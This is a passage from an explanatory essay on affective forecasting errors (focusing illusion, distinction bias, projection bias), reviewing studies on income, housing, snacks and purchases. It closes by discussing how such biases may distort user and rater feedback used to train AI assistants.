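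The study has other limits. Nobody moved, so the researchers compared some people's predictions with other people's reports. Californians may also judge their lives by higher local standards, in which case equal satisfaction scores could hide a real difference in daily mood. Schkade and Kahneman thought some people probably move to California because they mistakenly believe it will make them happier, but they did not test this. They ended by warning that whatever people focus on will matter less than people expect. In a footnote, they added that the problem is less severe when people focus on things that really are important.

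### Income and mood

Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues looked for the same error in beliefs about money. They asked working women in Texas what percentage of the previous day they had spent in a bad mood, and asked them to predict that percentage for people in various circumstances. They compared the predictions with the reports of women in those circumstances.

| Circumstances compared | Reported difference in time spent in a bad mood (percentage points) | Predicted difference |
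|---|---|---|
| Household income under $20,000 or over $100,000 | 12.2 | 32.0 |
| Close or loose supervision at work | 17.4 | 42.1 |
| No health insurance or excellent benefits | 4.5 | 30.5 |
| Living alone or married (women over 40) | −1.7 | 13.2 |

The women correctly predicted that people with low incomes would be in a worse mood than people with high incomes, but they exaggerated the gap. The larger error was about people with low incomes, whom they expected to spend 58% of the day in a bad mood, when the true figure was 32%. For people with high incomes, they predicted 26%, and the true figure was 20%.

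The predictions also exaggerated the effect of benefits more than the effect of supervision. The difference in benefits mattered about three-quarters as much as the difference in supervision in the predictions, but about a quarter as much in the reports. Someone choosing between a job with good insurance and a job with a relaxed boss could therefore choose wrongly, even though she is right that both are good to have. However, these figures compare groups of women, so they do not show how much getting health insurance would improve an individual's mood. Some of the groups were also small (59 women with high incomes and 64 with low ones).

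Kahneman and colleagues gave two reasons why money matters less than people expect. First, people with high incomes spend most of the day thinking about other things. Second, they spend their time differently from how others imagine. People who imagine being richer may picture themselves watching a large television or playing golf. In American time-use data, men with household incomes of at least $100,000 spent 37% of their waking time working and commuting, and 20% on passive leisure such as television. Men with incomes under $20,000 spent 29% of their waking time on work and commuting, and 35% on passive leisure. Someone who pictures the golf and forgets the longer hours makes a factual error about what she will be doing, even if she predicts her feelings about both activities perfectly.

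The correlation between income and happiness depends heavily on how happiness is measured. Among 745 women in Columbus, Ohio, income had a correlation of 0.32 with satisfaction with life as a whole, but only 0.06 with average happiness over the previous day. The researchers suggested that a question about life as a whole makes people think about their income and status, so the question itself may produce part of the higher figure.

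### What later research on income changes

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that people's daily mood improved with income only up to about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, found no such limit. He used smartphones to collect about 1.7 million answers from 33,391 employed Americans about how they felt at the moment. Average happiness rose steadily with the logarithm of income, so a doubling of income went with about the same improvement at any level.

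The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, confirmed that average happiness keeps rising at high incomes. They found a plateau only among the least happy 15–20% of people, whose happiness stopped improving at about $100,000. They explained that the 2010 study had missed the rise among happier people because its yes-or-no questions about the previous day could not distinguish a fairly happy person from a very happy one. Most people with high incomes already gave the most positive answers.

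Even the plateau among the unhappy is doubtful. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointed out that the three researchers had taken the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it from the new data. When he let the data determine the shape of the relationship, a straight line fitted about as well as a curve. Other surveys have produced different results. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* (2022) reports that researchers found no relationship between income and daily happiness in the American Time Use Survey, and that others replicated this in a German panel.

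The later evidence weakens one claim from 2006. The abstract of *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?* calls the belief that high income goes with good mood "mostly illusory". But in the largest set of real-time reports, people with higher incomes feel better on average, even well above $100,000. This gives some support to a person who expects a better-paid but otherwise identical job to improve her mood a little.

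The improvement is small, though. In Killingsworth's data, the correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income is 0.09, and typical happiness at $250,000 is only about five points out of 100 higher than at $15,000, or a little over one point for each doubling of income. The 2023 analysis did not include people's predictions, so it cannot show whether they still exaggerate the difference, but an effect this small is easy to exaggerate. Like the earlier work, it compares people with different incomes and does not measure what happens when someone gets a raise.

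### Houses at Harvard

People comparing several options tend to notice what differs between them. In 2003, Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert studied how this affects forecasts, using the lottery that assigns Harvard students to the houses where they live after their first year. They asked first-year students to predict how each house would affect their experience, and later compared these predictions with how the students felt.

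In the writer Charles Montgomery's account of the results, quoted by the decision-making blog Farnam Street, students in the houses they had dreaded were happier than they had expected, and students in the most desirable houses were less happy than they had expected. The popular houses did not make people much happier than the unpopular ones. The students had given too much weight to obvious differences, such as location and architecture, and too little to the friendships and sense of community they could find in any house.

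Students cannot leave an unpopular house as easily as they can exchange an art poster, so they may also have made the best of it. Overweighting the differences between houses would explain both why the unpopular houses turned out better than expected and why the popular ones turned out worse, whereas coping could explain only the first result.

A student who ignores what the houses share can still rank them correctly. If friendships are equally good in every house, forgetting them only makes her expect the lottery to matter more than it will. She ranks the houses wrongly when she gives too much weight to one difference, such as handsome architecture, compared with another, such as the walk to class. Even then, the mistake has little effect on her happiness if students are about equally happy in all the houses.

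Later, less formal evidence suggests the same thing. The Harvard Open Data Project's *Harvard's Most and Least Desired Houses* (2017) compared first-year students' rankings with a 2015 satisfaction survey by the student newspaper. Some of the lowest-ranked houses had above-average satisfaction. But the rankings and satisfaction scores came from different students, so the comparison does not show that any individual made a bad forecast.

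### Distinction bias

People comparing houses, jobs or two AI answers for training data see their options side by side. After choosing a home or a job, they mostly experience it without the alternatives to compare it with. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argued that this change leads people to overestimate how much some differences will matter. When two houses are compared side by side, it is easy to see that 4,000 square feet is bigger than 3,000. A person who lives in either house knows it is large, but has no precise sense of how much happier another 1,000 square feet would make her.

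Hsee and Zhang expected people to make this error about differences of degree, but not about differences between something good and something bad. An hour's drive to work is unpleasant even for someone who never compares it with a shorter one. People might therefore accept a long commute to get a bigger house and be less happy as a result.

In their first study, students imagined selling a book of their own poems. Some compared four possible outcomes and predicted their happiness in each, from 1 to 9. Their average ratings were 1.7 for no sales, 3.3 for 80 copies, 6.3 for 160 and 8.5 for 240. Others saw only one outcome each, and the averages for the same four outcomes were 2.2, 7.1, 7.6 and 7.9. Selling 80 copies looked poor only to students who could compare it with the higher figures.

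In another study, Hsee and Zhang tested whether the error leads people to choose something they enjoy less. They let students at a Chinese university choose between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate for themselves, and the same share chose it for other students, although the researchers had asked them to make the others as happy as possible.

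The researchers gave other students one of the options without telling them about the alternative. On a scale from −4 to +4, those who wrote about a success reported an average happiness of 2.41, and those who wrote about a failure reported −0.71. Both groups also rated the task and the chocolate separately.

| Difference in happiness | Predicted by students choosing for others | Reported by students given one option |
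|---|---|---|
| Writing about a success instead of a failure | 2.71 | 4.52 |
| Eating 15 grams of chocolate instead of 5 | 2.20 | −0.29 |

The students who chose overestimated the effect of the chocolate and underestimated the effect of the task. The first result is less certain than it looks, because everyone who got the larger chocolate ate it while writing about a failure, which may have made it less enjoyable. Either way, the option most people chose made people less happy than the other option did.

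Students forecast well when they were not comparing options, so ignorance of the tasks does not explain the error. Just before they started, students who had only one option predicted how they would feel overall. Their predictions averaged 2.52 for the success and −0.65 for the failure, very close to what they later reported.

The mispredictions in the table do not fully explain the choices either. Students who chose for themselves predicted that the success story would add 3.13 points of happiness and the larger chocolate only 1.29. If they had added up their ratings, most would probably have chosen the success. The chocolate apparently counted for more when they compared whole options than when they rated each part. To check whether people had chosen for some reason other than happiness, Hsee and Zhang asked 33 more students which option would make others happier. About 66% named the failure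 with the larger chocolate, so most people seemed to expect that option to be more enjoyable.

The bias does not affect every comparison. When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales of the poetry book with a professor's grade, students gave almost the same ratings whether they saw one grade or all four, because they already knew how good a B was. People may therefore compare options more accurately when they know the attributes well. When the attributes are less familiar, Hsee and Zhang advise people to imagine living with each option by itself before choosing.

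Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the original studies with 824 online participants and replicated only the results for the poetry book. In the other original study, people predicted that a list of 25 positive or negative words would affect them more than a list of 10, but those who read the lists felt about the same regardless of length. In the new version, participants copied and pasted the words, and those who compared the tasks did not consistently overestimate the effect of a longer list. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication, with a mixed outcome.

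The successful half involved only imagined book sales, so the claim that people choose options they will enjoy less still depends mainly on the chocolate study and a similar experiment by Hsee and Zhang. In that experiment, most people chose a quieter noise with an ugly picture, but people were happier with a louder noise and a picture of a cute baby.

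## Projection bias: predicting future tastes from the present state

Projection bias leads a person to expect her future tastes to be more like her present ones than they will be. It depends on her state when she makes the prediction, such as hunger, tiredness or anger, whereas the focusing illusion depends on what she notices when she compares her options. For example, a hungry shopper knows that dinner will take away her appetite, but she still buys more food than she will want afterwards.

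Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) expressed this bias as a formula in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*. They argued that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much, so their predictions fall somewhere between their present tastes and their true future ones.

### The model

Suppose a person in state s predicts how much she will enjoy something in a later state s′. In the simplest version of the model,

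predicted utility = (1 − α) u(c, s′) + α u(c, s)

Here c is what she consumes, which can be a meal or any other experience, such as owning a car or living with an illness. The function u is the utility, or satisfaction, she gets from c in a particular state. So u(c, s′) is the satisfaction she will get later, and u(c, s) is what she would get if she had the same thing now. α is the weight she gives to her present tastes. She predicts correctly if α is 0, and expects to feel exactly as she would now if α is 1.

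Take a hungry person with an α of 0.4 who is choosing something to eat at a time when she will be full.

| Option | Utility when hungry | Utility when full | Her prediction for when she is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snack | 10 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Alternative | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

Her prediction for the snack is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4. She picks it and gets 4, when she could have had 5. Since the prediction equals 4 + 6α, she would make the same mistake with any α above 1/6.

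Now suppose she is full and choosing for a time when she will be hungry. She predicts 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 for the snack instead of 10. Her error is again 2.4 points, but she still picks the snack, which is now the right choice. Projection bias also does no harm if a change of state affects both options equally, because her two predictions are then off by the same amount.

Loewenstein and colleagues accept that this version is too simple as a general definition. It uses one α for every kind of state, so a person who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine would be equally bad at imagining thirst and addiction. It also makes the bias equally strong in both directions, although a full person might imagine hunger better than a hungry person imagines being full. And it assumes that people don't notice the error while making it, though they may still know about it in general, like shoppers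 who have learned not to buy food on an empty stomach.

The formula also applies to slow changes, such as getting used to an illness. A healthy person who judges life on dialysis partly by her present tastes will expect it to be worse than patients find it. Loewenstein and colleagues therefore count much of the evidence for the impact bias, including the tenure study, as evidence for projection bias too. They cite experiments by Peter Ubel and others that help distinguish projection bias from focalism. Getting healthy people to think about how patients adapt sometimes moved their estimates of patients' quality of life closer to what patients report. Drawing their attention away from the illness lowered the estimates, whereas focalism implies it should have raised them.

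Noise may be an exception to the model. People seem to expect to get used to it, but they tend to become more irritated. They get the direction of the change wrong, which the formula does not allow.

### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Hunger is a cleaner test than illness because everyone has often been both hungry and full. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam to choose a free snack that the researchers would bring a week later. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts.

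Half the employees chose their snack right after lunch and half in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry. Within each half, the researchers promised some people the snack after lunch and others in the late afternoon, which made four groups of 50. The table shows how many in each group chose an unhealthy snack.

| State when choosing | Snack to arrive when hungry | Snack to arrive when full |
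|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

(The counts in the paper give 44% rather than 42%.) Both rows fall from left to right, so people took their future hunger into account. But their present hunger also mattered (p < 0.004), although it should have been irrelevant to what they would want in a week.

We can roughly estimate α by assuming that people who chose in the same state in which they would eat show what everyone really wanted. Hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full were then about a third of the way from the right answer to their present tastes, and full people choosing for a time when they would be hungry were about two-fifths of the way. These figures are only a loose guide because they are based on shares of people rather than amounts of satisfaction.

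A week later the researchers came back and let everyone choose again on the spot. Most of those who had ordered fruit now took something unhealthy (82% of the hungry ones and between 62% and 69% of the full ones). Hardly anyone switched the other way. Read and van Leeuwen explain the switch by impatience, meaning the extra pull of a pleasure that is available immediately. They don't think people had learned more about what they really wanted, because even those who were hungry on both occasions switched, and they could have known what they would want just by consulting their appetite.

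To keep impatience out of their measure of projection bias, the researchers compared only choices people made a week ahead, so everyone had the same wait and the fruit would arrive at the same time as the chocolate. Hunger could still have made people care less about the future in general. *You are not yourself when you're hungry*, an article from the Psychonomic Society, describes an experiment in which people either fasted for 10 hours or ate within 2 hours of the test, then chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* (2019) reports that hungry people valued delayed rewards less, even when the reward was not food. A hungry office worker may therefore order a chocolate bar because she cares less about her weight next year, even if she predicts her appetite perfectly.

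Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which heroin addicts at a clinic chose between extra cash and an extra dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute, either of which they would receive at a visit five days later. Patients who chose just before receiving their current dose valued the extra dose almost twice as highly as those who chose just after it. Craving might make people impatient, but impatience doesn't easily explain this difference, because the drug and the cash would arrive on the same day.

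### Why one keen day is enough to buy

Purchases provide evidence from outside such experiments, and the model predicts that how people feel on the day they shop will affect what they buy. Suppose a tent costs £110 and will last for 100 days of use, giving its owner an average of £1 of enjoyment a day. That is £100 in total, so the tent isn't worth buying. But if she shops on a day when she is keen on camping, she would get £1.50 of enjoyment from using it that day. With an α of 0.4 she expects £1.20 a day, or £120 in total, and she buys the tent.

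On a dull day she makes the opposite error and undervalues the tent. This matters less because she can come back and buy it another day, whereas people usually keep a bad tent once they've bought it. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that people with several chances to buy will tend to buy too much. They suggest that shops are using exciting displays and quick checkouts to catch customers while they are briefly keen, and that laws allowing buyers to cancel within a few days protect people by giving them time to cool down.

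### Cold days and returned orders

Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for this error in catalogue orders of cold-weather items. If people order these items partly because they are cold at the time, some should later change their minds. The researchers estimated that customers were 3.95 percent more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F (about 17°C) lower on the day they ordered it. This effect is modest for such a large temperature difference.

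Returns are useful evidence because they don't depend on happiness scales or on how people interpret questions about their feelings. A customer who sends back a coat has reversed her own choice and gone to some trouble to do so.

Returns also help to rule out sensible reasons for ordering in cold weather. On a freezing day, a customer might correctly conclude that the winter will be hard or that her old coat is worn out. If so, she should be no more likely than anyone else to return the new coat. Customers also return clothes that don't fit, but there is no obvious reason why clothes ordered on cold days should fit worse.

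This test does not rule out other explanations. A cold spell might attract casual shoppers who return more of what they buy in any weather. Or the cold might make a customer notice how warm a coat is and overlook its colour and price, which would be a focusing illusion. She would regret the order whether the cause was a focusing illusion or projection bias, so a higher rate of returns is better evidence that customers made a mistake than that projection bias caused it.

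Returns probably also understate how many people chose badly, because people value things more once they own them. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who had received a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay only $1.85. Both groups underestimated the effect of ownership, even though they earned money for accurate guesses. The owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Each guess was a little less than halfway from the true figure to the group's own valuation. A customer who expects to send a coat back if she doesn't love it may therefore become attached to it and keep it, even though she would not order it again.

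### Convertibles in the sun

The largest study of weather and purchases, *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (Busse, Pope and colleagues, 2015), used data on more than 40 million vehicle transactions. An earlier version, *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, reports that the weather at the time of purchase strongly affected whether people bought a convertible, a four-wheel drive or a black car. It also covers four million house purchases, and reports that a swimming pool or central air conditioning added more to the value of a house when the buyer signed the contract in summer than in winter.

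A buyer will own a car through many kinds of weather, and she can learn almost nothing about the next few years from one sunny afternoon. The researchers concluded that standard economic theory could not account for the pattern in car purchases. Home purchases are easier to explain without projection bias. People who particularly want a pool may prefer to look for a house in summer, and someone who buys in summer can start swimming sooner.

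Even if the weather leads buyers astray, it could do so in more than one way. The earlier version's title names projection bias, but the published paper has a neutral title and its abstract lists three possible biases: present bias (impatience), projection bias and salience. With salience, sunshine draws a buyer's attention to the folding roof, as the harbour view caught the renter's attention in Bristol. With projection bias, she may consider every feature of the car and still overestimate how much she will enjoy the open roof in November. Either error would increase convertible sales on sunny days, so sales figures alone cannot show which one buyers are making.

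The remedies would differ, though. A list of the car's other features might help a buyer who has overlooked them, but it would not help her imagine being cold.

### Tired people and future work

Experiments on tedious work give researchers more control over people's states. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, had 100 participants choose how many dull transcription tasks to do at various wages. The participants made these choices over seven weeks, both for immediate work and for work on later dates.

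The researchers separated impatience from projection bias by varying both when the work would take place and when they asked about it. Participants wanted 10–12% fewer tasks if they had to start at once than if they could do them on any future date. This difference reflects impatience, and the researchers estimated that participants gave later costs and benefits 83% of the weight of immediate ones. Participants also wanted 4–12% fewer tasks when asked just after working rather than just before. This second difference is the evidence of projection bias, because tired participants seemed to expect future work to feel as unpleasant as it did at that moment.

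The researchers estimate that the participants foresaw no more than 24% of their own impatience. This misprediction is separate from the impatience itself, since a person can knowingly prefer to put off unpleasant work.

People may also want less work after doing some because they have just found out how boring it is, in which case they have corrected a factual mistake. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Failures in Forecasting*, designed an experiment to test this. Workers did either 5 or 20 tedious tasks and then said how many more they would do for extra pay. Other participants, the predictors, did the same tasks and earned money for guessing the workers' answers.

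Predictors guessed accurately on average when they were as fresh or as tired as the workers. Otherwise their guesses were biased towards what people in their own state would do. Fresh predictors overestimated how much tired workers would do by about 50%, and tired predictors underestimated how much fresh workers would do by about 21%.

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch estimated that uncertainty about how unpleasant the task would become accounted for roughly as much of the larger error as projection bias did. But this uncertainty cannot explain why predictors' second guesses about fresh workers were less accurate than their first. The predictors made their first guesses while fresh, and those guesses were accurate on average. After more work they knew the task better but were tired, and they lowered their guesses by about 19%, which reduced their expected earnings.

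The researchers also asked fresh workers to predict how much work they themselves would be willing to do when tired, and they overestimated it by about 30%. So people may predict their own tastes somewhat better than other people's, though Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch call this evidence only suggestive. The fresh workers also had little experience of the task, so projection bias may not explain the whole 30%.

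Projection bias can affect plans as well as single choices. *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021) applies the formula for the bias to decisions about work. Someone who plans a project while she is fresh may take on more than she will want to do once she is tired. She may then work hard on it and never finish.

### How large is the bias?

No single value of α fits all this evidence. The snack study suggests a value between 0.3 and 0.4, and the guesses about mugs suggest about 0.45, though those were about other people. The percentages from the experiments on work measure how far an answer moved. That depends on how much tiredness really changes people's willingness to work as well as on the weight they give to their present state, so the percentages are not values of α.

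Later models also use α differently. *Probe* (2023) describes a recommender system that learns each user's projection bias from past choices. The system has two coefficients, α+ and α−, and a value of 1 means no bias. Values above 1 mean users underestimate a future preference, and values below 1 mean they overestimate it.

The research is also fairly thin. *Time's Influence*, a systematic review by Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei (2026), covers empirical studies of how biases affect decisions over time. Its search of two large databases found only 18 studies of projection bias that met its criteria, compared with 37 of the impact bias and 78 of present bias. Still, the error appears with hunger, craving, ownership and tiredness, and different studies rule out different alternative explanations. The evidence that present states influence choices about the future is therefore stronger than the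 evidence for any particular value of α.

### The states in which people ask for advice

None of these studies involved an AI assistant, so it is an inference that projection bias also affects people who consult one while angry, distressed or in a hurry.

Suppose the woman in Leeds asks about the job in Bristol on the evening after a row with her manager. She knows she will calm down, but she may underestimate how much. Advice to resign the next morning could then seem better to her than advice to wait a week, even if both answers describe the job accurately and she considers every aspect of the move. If the assistant also drafts her resignation letter, she may send it before her mood changes and regret it afterwards.

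Loewenstein and colleagues extend their argument to lasting decisions people make in a passing state, such as proposing marriage when newly in love or saying something unforgivable in a rage. They also cite research suggesting that depressed people project their present feelings onto both the future and the past. In one study, 168 cancer patients in end-of-life care rated their will to live on a 100-point scale. Their ratings fluctuated by an average of 30% within 12 hours and by more than 60% within 30 days. A user's approval of advice about a serious decision could likewise depend heavily on the hour she asked for it.

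Calm people can make the reverse error when they plan for a crisis. In another study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, 10% of healthy people said they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to live three months longer, compared with 42% of cancer patients. The study compared two groups of people, who may have differed in ways other than their health. But a healthy user who approves of an assistant's draft of her living will could be underestimating how much she will want three more months.

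Some of these errors would cancel out across users if people asked for advice at random moments. But people probably ask about resigning mostly after bad days, just as they buy tents when they feel keen on camping, so immediate approval would favour drastic advice on average. A later rating would come from a different state, though not necessarily a neutral one.

Paid raters may make a different mistake, which is to overestimate how much effort the person asking is willing to make. Raters are probably calmer and less tired than many of the people whose questions they read. In Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's experiment, fresh predictors badly overestimated how much tired people were willing to do. Similarly, a rater working in the morning might prefer a thorough twelve-step plan when the exhausted person who asked for help would give up after two steps.

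## When a forecasting error changes which option comes first

A hungry shopper who expects too much from a snack may still be right to buy it. The argument for hindsight ratings therefore depends on errors that lead people to prefer the wrong option. Developers mostly train AI assistants on comparisons, which record only which of two answers a rater preferred. If raters expected every answer to feel twice as good as it will, the error would not change which ones they picked.

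A thumbs-up works differently because the user judges one answer against her own standard. Suppose she approves of any advice that she expects to bring her happiness to at least 6 out of 10. If she overestimates everything by 2 points, she also approves of advice that will bring her happiness to only 4.

### The parts of a forecast

A simple formula separates the harmless errors from the harmful ones:

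forecast = a + b × (true value) + option-specific error + noise

The true value is how good an option will actually feel. The numbers a and b are the same for every option the person is considering. If she compares options A and B, the difference between her forecasts is

b × (true difference) + (difference in option-specific errors) + (difference in noise)

The constant a has disappeared, which is why overestimating both Bristol and Leeds by 2 points did no harm in the earlier example.

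The multiplier b stretches or shrinks the differences between options. If two options are truly worth 2 and 1 and a person doubles both, she forecasts 4 and 2 and still ranks them correctly. But suppose the first option also requires 1.5 more in money or effort, measured on the same scale, and she judges that amount correctly. Subtracting it leaves true values of 0.5 and 1, so the second option is better, but her forecasts become 2.5 and 2, so she ranks the first one higher.

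| Option | True value | Forecast | Extra cost | True value after cost | Forecast after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If she predicts twice the actual benefit, she will pay 1.5 for an improvement worth 1. If she had doubled the cost as well, she would have chosen correctly. A multiplier (b) below 1 causes the opposite mistake. With b at 0.5, she would refuse to pay 0.75 for the same improvement. Only a negative b reverses the order by itself, as when the Chicago commuters expected talking to a stranger to be less pleasant than sitting alone.

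Option-specific errors raise or lower the forecast for one option relative to another. If b is 1 and the better option leads by 1 point, a person ranks the worse option first only if she overrates it by more than 1 point relative to the better one. *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* reports uneven errors like these. People who unexpectedly failed at a negotiation after making reasonably high offers felt less regret than they had predicted. Students who got higher marks than they expected had overpredicted their rejoicing and slightly underpredicted their regret. Someone who expects too much regret from one outcome and too little from another may choose the wrong option, even if her errors average out to zero.

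Noise is whatever changes from one forecast to the next, such as which anecdote about Bristol she happens to remember. It averages out over many raters, but a person making a single choice has only one forecast for each option. Exaggeration can help her, because if b rises from 1 to 2 and the noise stays the same size, the true difference is easier to detect and she orders the options correctly more often.

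### Who will feel worse, and which option will feel worse

Most studies of impact bias measured absolute accuracy, which is how close the predicted level of feeling is to the level experienced. Relative accuracy is how well people predict which events or options will feel better than others. Researchers usually measure it with a correlation, which, like a ranking, stays the same if someone adds 2 to all her forecasts or doubles them.

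In 2012 the psychologists Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed the raw data from 11 articles, covering 16 studies and 1,074 people. Each person had forecast their feelings about an event and later reported how they felt about that same event. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, Mathieu and Gosling found that people forecast better in relative terms than in absolute ones. Gosling gave the example of two students who fail a test. One expects to feel really awful and feels only awful, while the other expects to be moderately upset and is mildly upset. Both overestimate how bad they will feel, but their forecasts correctly predict who will take it harder. He suggested that an HIV clinic could use such forecasts to decide which clients will need the most support after a positive test.

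This kind of relative accuracy is measured across people, but someone making a choice has to compare options. Suppose Ann and Ben each predict how happy they would be in two cities.

| Person | Bristol, predicted | Bristol, actual | Leeds, predicted | Leeds, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Ben | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Ann expects to be happier than Ben in both cities, and she is, so their forecasts have perfect relative accuracy across people. But both would choose Bristol, even though they would be happier in Leeds.

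Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, interpret the meta-analysis as showing that people accurately predict which positive events will make them happy. That is too strong a conclusion if the analysis only compared people's positions within a group. In their own study, 295 people each named a good or bad event due in about four weeks and rated from 1 to 10 how they expected to feel afterwards. The forecasts correlated with what people reported by phone on the day, and were half a point too low on average. The events ranged from a grandson's first birthday to telling relatives about poor medical results, so much of the correlation could come from people simply telling good events from bad ones.

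Even forecasts several years ahead can accurately predict who will feel better or worse than others. Doré, Meksin and colleagues (2016), in *Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001*, followed 202 Americans for ten years. People who predicted one more point of negative emotion on a five-point scale later reported, on average, 0.61 points more after one year, 0.68 after two and 0.84 after seven.

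Participants also foresaw which emotions would last. Just after the attacks they felt about as much fear as anger, but they predicted that a year later anger would be 0.50 points stronger than fear, and the actual difference was 0.52. This is closer to ranking options, because each person rated both emotions. But the participants already knew how the attacks had made them feel, and only about a tenth of the original respondents completed all four surveys.

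### Forecasts in daily life

To test whether someone can rank her own options, researchers need several forecasts from her. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies that collected such forecasts.

In the first, 209 people in Australia rated four positive and four negative feelings, from 0 to 100, up to nine times a day for a week. Each evening they also rated the whole day and predicted how they would feel the next day. At the start they predicted their feelings for the whole week. They were meant to look back on the week at the end, but because of a programming error only 157 did.

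Each morning for two weeks, the 69 local college students and Stanford University alumni in the second study named the event they were least looking forward to. They predicted how it would make them feel, from 1 to 5, and in the evening they reported how it had made them feel. Both questions were about the event, so the study avoids the mismatch between questions that Levine and colleagues criticised.

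| Forecast | Compared with | Slope, positive feelings | Slope, negative feelings | Average error, positive | Average error, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next day | Feelings in the moment | 0.26 | 0.25 | +3.3 | +5.7 |
| Next day | End-of-day recollection | 0.31 | 0.27 | +2.1 | −0.2 |
| Next week | Feelings in the moment | 0.43 | 0.40 | +3.3 | +16.0 |
| Next week | End-of-week recollection | 0.11 | −0.01 | −2.2 | +8.1 |
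| Unpleasant event (scale 1–5) | Evening recollection | 0.61 | 0.48 | −0.15 | +0.16 |

A positive error is an overestimate. The slopes for days and events compare each person with herself. When someone predicted positive feelings 10 points above her usual prediction, her positive feelings in the moment were about 2.6 points higher than usual. The weekly slopes compare different people, since each person made only one weekly forecast.

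Moeck and colleagues conclude that people forecast reasonably well in everyday life. The average errors are small, except for negative feelings over a week. But the slopes for days show that people could tell only roughly which days would be better. The same daily forecasts look much more accurate when different people are compared, with slopes of 0.79 to 0.93. People who generally expect good days do generally have them, but that doesn't help anyone choose between one day and another.

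Some of the error in forecasting days must come from not knowing what will happen. Someone who expects a pleasant Tuesday and then gets a flat tyre might have accurately predicted how she would feel about the tyre if anyone had asked. The forecasts of unpleasant events had higher slopes, perhaps because people knew what was coming. However, participants did not rate the other events of the day, so the study cannot show whether the meeting they dreaded most was the worst part of the day.

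*Anticipation and Motivation as Predictors of Leisure and Social Enjoyment and Engagement* also found only a weak link between anticipated pleasure and later enjoyment of activities among young people with and without symptoms of depression.

Daily forecasts were closer to people's recollections than to their feelings in the moment. For negative feelings, the average error almost disappeared when the researchers compared forecasts with the evening's recollection instead. The researchers suggest that people rely on memory both to predict a day and to look back on it. Recollections may therefore share some of the errors in forecasts, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

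The weekly forecasts are an exception. They predicted who would feel better or worse in the moment, but not who would remember a better or worse week. Moeck and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of responses may explain this, but it probably doesn't fully, because the 95% confidence intervals for the slopes with recollection reach only 0.26 for positive feelings and 0.13 for negative ones, well below the slopes of about 0.4 for feelings in the moment.

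### Accurate on average, wrong about the meal

Familiar experiences such as eating should be easier to predict. Villinger, Wahl and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, asked 73 people in Germany to predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much they would enjoy their meals over the coming weeks. For 14 days, participants then rated each meal or snack as soon as they finished it, and they rated 2,898 in total.

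The average forecast was 79.9 and the average enjoyment was 80.8, so there was no impact bias. But 30 people expected too much and 43 too little, and their errors cancelled out. The average absolute difference between a forecast and the rating of a meal was 15.8 points. The spread of the scores implies a correlation of only about 0.3 between what people expected and how much they enjoyed their meals overall.

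The figure of 15.8 overstates how badly people forecast. Each person made one general forecast, which the researchers compared with her rating of every meal she ate. A typical person's ratings had a standard deviation of about 12 points, so even a perfect forecast of her average would have missed individual meals by roughly 9. Nobody predicted which dishes they would prefer, so the study does not test how well people rank dishes. It does show that individual errors can be large even when they average out to zero.

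### How often would the better option come first?

A correlation can be hard to interpret as a risk of choosing badly. Suppose a person's forecasts and the true values of her options follow a joint normal distribution, meaning that both have bell-shaped spreads and a straight-line relationship, with correlation r. She picks two options at random. The difference between her two forecasts and the difference between the two true values then also have correlation r. Her order is correct if both differences have the same sign, and the probability of this is

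P(correct order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians.

| Correlation r | Chance of ordering a pair correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 1 | 100% |

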